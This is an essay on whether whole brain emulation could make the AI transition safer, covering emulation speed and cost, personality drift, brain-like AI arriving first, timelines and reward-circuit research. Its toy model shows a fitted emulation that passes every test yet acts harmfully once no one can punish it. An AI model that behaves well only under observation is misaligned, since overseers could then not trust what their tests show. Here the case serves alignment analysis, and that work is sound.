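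How much power emulations would have depends partly on their speed. Salamon and Shulman imagine a country with a four-year lead over its rivals and emulations that run a thousand times faster than real time. Those emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a skeptical 2026 memo, estimates that current connections between chips would limit emulations to about five times real time. At that speed, the same lead would give them 20 subjective years. Each emulation would also need around 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. These estimates are rough, but they make it hard to imagine copying thousands of trusted people early on.

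Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also think the risk depends heavily on computer security, because emulation is more likely to destabilize relations between countries if computing power is easy to steal.

Owners could try to make an emulation smarter, but Salamon warns that once people start editing, "the brains can become inhuman fast". Small chemical changes already alter personality, and greatly increasing intelligence would be a much bigger intervention. The owners could compare the edited mind with a saved copy, but they would expect many differences and would have to work out which ones mattered.

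Testing and resetting a mind also raises a moral problem. If a human emulation can suffer, restarting it thousands of times to see when it misbehaves could be a serious wrong. Salamon and Shulman acknowledge that moral objections might prevent some of the controls they describe. Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss the conflict between aligning AI systems, including emulations, and treating them ethically. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy.

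### Small errors in a copied person

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) expects crude emulations to come before accurate ones and to produce a "distorted human-ish mind". An emulation may need less accuracy to do useful work than to keep a person's values, so companies could have a reason to stop improving it too early.

Eth is more optimistic about small mistakes, because brains tolerate small disturbances. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests this is true of only part of what a brain does. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the rules by which neurons pass on signals from moment to moment seem fairly robust. The rules by which neurons change over hours and days seem much more sensitive. Benzodiazepines interfere with forming memories, SSRI antidepressants alter emotional processing,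 and a difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think.

The personality of an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore drift, like that of someone on a long course of an unfamiliar drug. The emulation could pass a week of interviews and still become a noticeably different person after a year. Testing for this would be slow, especially if the emulation ran at close to human speed.

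Byrnes is concerned about a different part of the brain, the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks contain most of the innate drives, including the social instincts from which he believes morality develops. He thinks the cortex and some other regions run general learning algorithms, and neuroscientists interested in algorithms mostly study those regions. If they understood the cortex first and built an emulation using rough guesses for the drives, it could be as intelligent as the original person but lack the social instincts that made that person safe.

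### When training fills the gaps

The most serious problem for the alignment argument is how modelers would fill in what they couldn't measure. In fly models, they often leave this to an optimizer. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that doing the same for a human emulation "degrades its safety case". The fitted parts would be whatever the optimizer found that worked, as in a language model, rather than copies of anything in the person.

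The post describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves just like a human over 30 seconds but whose learning rules came from training. It learns about as well as a person, but in an inhuman way, so it gradually becomes more alien. The post also argues that training signals for usefulness are much easier to find than signals for being humane. Training could therefore make an emulation more capable without making it more like the person.

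A toy example shows how a fitted emulation could pass every test and still have the wrong motives. Suppose a person's inclination to do something tempting is

$$y = 5 + a\,h + b\,r,$$

where $h$ is how much it would harm others and $r$ is the risk of punishment. The person acts if $y$ is positive. A conscientious person might have $a = -9$ and $b = -1$, so harm matters far more to them than punishment.

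Now suppose that in every test, the more harmful actions are also the riskier ones, so that $h = r$. The tests then reveal only the sum $a + b = -10$. An optimizer could just as easily settle on $a = -1$ and $b = -9$, which describes someone who mostly fears getting caught:

| Situation | Original person | Fitted emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Test: $h = 1$, $r = 1$ | −5, refuses | −5, refuses |
| Nobody can punish it: $h = 1$, $r = 0$ | −4, refuses | +4, acts |

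A powerful emulation might be in the second situation. More tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two minds, because the minds give identical answers whenever $h$ equals $r$.

The best reply is that an emulation also has measured parts, which rule out many of the minds that an optimizer could otherwise produce. In the example, suppose a brain scan shows that $a$ is −9, give or take 30%. The optimizer can then set $a$ only between −11.7 and −6.3, and at any value in that range the mind refuses even when punishment is impossible. A fairly inaccurate scan can therefore be enough, as long as it measures something that the tests didn't determine.

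The fly results support both sides. In the motion-vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues, the wiring greatly narrowed the possibilities, but some of the fitted models still had a motion detector that preferred the wrong direction. A recording from the right neuron would have shown which models had this error.

That remedy may not be available for people. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* quotes Zanichelli and colleagues as saying that recordings of individual cells across a human brain "will likely remain permanently out of reach". If their plan to apply rules learned from small animals works, modelers could set most of the emulation's parameters without training it on human behavior. But they would still have to show that those rules hold for the human circuits behind guilt or loyalty.

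A fitted emulation is partly a learned system, and how much that matters depends on how much of it is fitted and which parts. Shiu's fly brain model has one adjustable number, which could hardly encode a hidden motive. In a human emulation, fitting the early visual system would probably be less worrying than fitting the circuits that make other people's pain unpleasant.

A partly learned emulation might still be safer than a fully learned system, but its developers couldn't infer that from the original person's trustworthiness alone. They would need to test it in unfamiliar situations and look inside it for signs of motives the person didn't have, much as developers already test and inspect language models. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that language models will have an advantage here, because researchers can see more of their internal states and will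 have spent far more effort on aligning and testing them.

### What flies can test

Fly simulations test whether a brain's structure produces its functions. They can't test whether human values survive copying, because flies don't make promises or decide whether to misuse power. Mice and monkeys are closer to humans, but Byrnes suspects that the innate drives behind human social behavior may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

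One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* sees a practical advantage in emulating fruit flies first, then mice and small primates. People can tell whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse, but they may not be able to tell whether an AI smarter than they are is aligned. Testing these animal emulations would show researchers early on which biological details matter, though not whether they had preserved a trait that appears only in humans.

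Researchers could still study simpler versions of the problem in flies. For example, they could teach a fly to avoid an odor, map its brain, and test whether a model built from the map avoids the odor too. The modelers shouldn't know which odor the fly had learned to avoid, and the interface mustn't determine whether the model approaches or retreats. In the simulation by Minnick and colleagues, the team's steering rule determined this, so a model like that can't yet show that a fly's preference comes entirely from its wiring.

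Another useful experiment would test fitted models outside the conditions they were fitted to. A team could fit many models to well-fed flies in a bright arena, keep those that matched the flies' behavior equally well, and test them against hungry flies in the dark. If the models all made similar, correct predictions, that would support the idea that wiring constrains a model enough to predict behavior in new conditions. If they disagreed, that would be a warning about human emulations, even though hunger is much simpler than morality.

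### Could brain-like AI come first?

Researchers can learn something useful for building AI from an incomplete emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* calls these partial brain emulations, which could include an accurate model of one neuron or of a small piece of cortex. AI companies could combine them with machine learning and get a more capable system that lacks human values. The post argues that solving 5% to 95% of the problem would be "quite bad", and that most projects that make progress will end up in that range. It cites Flourish, a company that it says has $500 million and wants to find the brain's core algorithm.

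Bostrom also expects attempts at emulation to lead to neuromorphic AI first. He would prefer a more mathematical approach because it would be more likely to force programmers to understand what they were building. Salamon and Shulman note that all three things emulation needs (better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) would also speed up brain-like AI.

Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a discussion in which Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much, since copying a brain doesn't necessarily require understanding its algorithms. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that scanning brains before anyone fully understands them might be safer, though they call this a weaker prediction. Byrnes thinks research aimed at a full human emulation is probably harmful by default, but he makes an exception for connectomics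 because he thinks a map of the cortex mostly shows what a brain has learned and reveals little about how it learns.

Emulation might also only postpone the dangerous step. Emulated researchers could go on to build more powerful AI, so humanity would face two risky transitions instead of one. Suppose that going straight to advanced AI has a probability $d$ of disaster. Introducing emulations has a probability $e$, and the later move to advanced AI with their help has a probability $a$. If an emulation project also has a probability $q$ of producing brain-like AI first, with a risk of disaster $n$, then the project reduces the overall danger only if

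$$q\,n + (1-q)\,\bigl[1-(1-e)(1-a)\bigr] < d.$$

With invented values of $d = 20\%$, $e = 5\%$, $a = 10\%$ and $n = 40\%$, the emulation route has a risk of 14.5% if it works as planned. The project is worthwhile only if $q$, the chance of getting brain-like AI first, is below about 22%. Someone who shares Eth's confidence in emulated researchers would choose a lower $a$. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* presumably implies a $q$ far above 22%.

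The formula assumes that one of these brain-based technologies arrives before ordinary AI becomes extremely powerful. That looks unlikely on current trends, because AI companies are making rapid progress without copying brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The danger that emulation research will speed up AI may therefore be smaller than critics fear, but only because emulation will probably arrive too late to help.

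### Comparing the timelines

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) thinks readers may live to see the first human brain running on a computer, probably "in the next few decades". His optimistic estimate, quoted in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. This assumes emulations of smaller brains succeed first, and he says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that.

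Schons began studying emulation mainly because he hoped it would reduce the risks from advanced AI. He is now "less certain", given how fast AI is developing, and puts more emphasis on what emulations could do for medicine and neuroscience.

Advanced AI is forecast to arrive much sooner. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If both forecasts are right, such AI will come about 20 years before a human emulation. It would still come first if the AI forecast were a decade too early.

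Very capable AI could speed up brain emulation. It might take over tracing neurons and correcting errors in the map, but it couldn't eliminate the laboratory work. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature, and technicians would need weeks to prepare a brain chemically before imaging it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human emulation would arrive at least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year after. By then, people would have had to decide whether to trust the AI that helped build the emulation.

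According to the memo, emulations could still matter mainly if there were a worldwide pause in AI development long enough to finish them. The memo's estimates are a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if they were, a 10% chance that such a pause would be possible, which multiply to 1%. These inputs are guesses, but the argument doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, because without a long pause there would be almost no time to align AI by first emulating a person.

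*Digital people could make AI safer* also concedes that emulated people seem far off. It suggests that the neuroscience could be useful sooner, for example by improving connections between brains and computers.

### What connectomics could offer sooner

The most promising near-term use of connectomics for alignment is probably to study how brains generate their motives. Many AI systems learn by trying to earn a reward, and someone has to decide what to reward. Byrnes wants to know how the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what people find rewarding, including how they make kindness feel good. He doesn't expect AI developers to discover this on their own, because they can build powerful AI without it.

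Marblestone and Payne similarly propose mapping the deep structures of the mammalian brain most relevant to reward, self-control and social behavior, which they say existing maps of brain tissue leave out. The new maps could give AI developers clues about how to design rewards that lead to good behavior.

Byrnes estimates that the part of the brain responsible for innate drives contains a few thousand groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully characterize about ten of them each year. At that rate, characterizing them all would take centuries. A connectome alone wouldn't identify the circuits for compassion, but it could help researchers choose which groups to study first.

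Even so, Byrnes has suggested 2040 or 2050 for a basic human connectome. He thinks there is a substantial chance, though less than 50%, that AGI is more than 20 years away, so a project on that schedule makes sense to him. It would be much too late if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. Schons thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, which is sooner but still after that date.

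There is also disagreement about whether studying rewards would be enough. In a reply to Byrnes, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this research is probably safe partly because it avoids the hardest question, whether an intelligent mind keeps its values as it changes itself. A good account of human reward circuits wouldn't answer that question, but it might still help developers give an AI better motives to begin with.

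Researchers already have complete maps of the fly's dopamine neurons, which signal reward and punishment, and can trace the neurons that feed into them. They could then use light to switch those inputs on or off and see what the fly learns to seek or avoid. This would show in detail how the fly's brain turns taste, pain and hunger into signals it learns from, although the circuits for kindness would have to come from an animal that has them.
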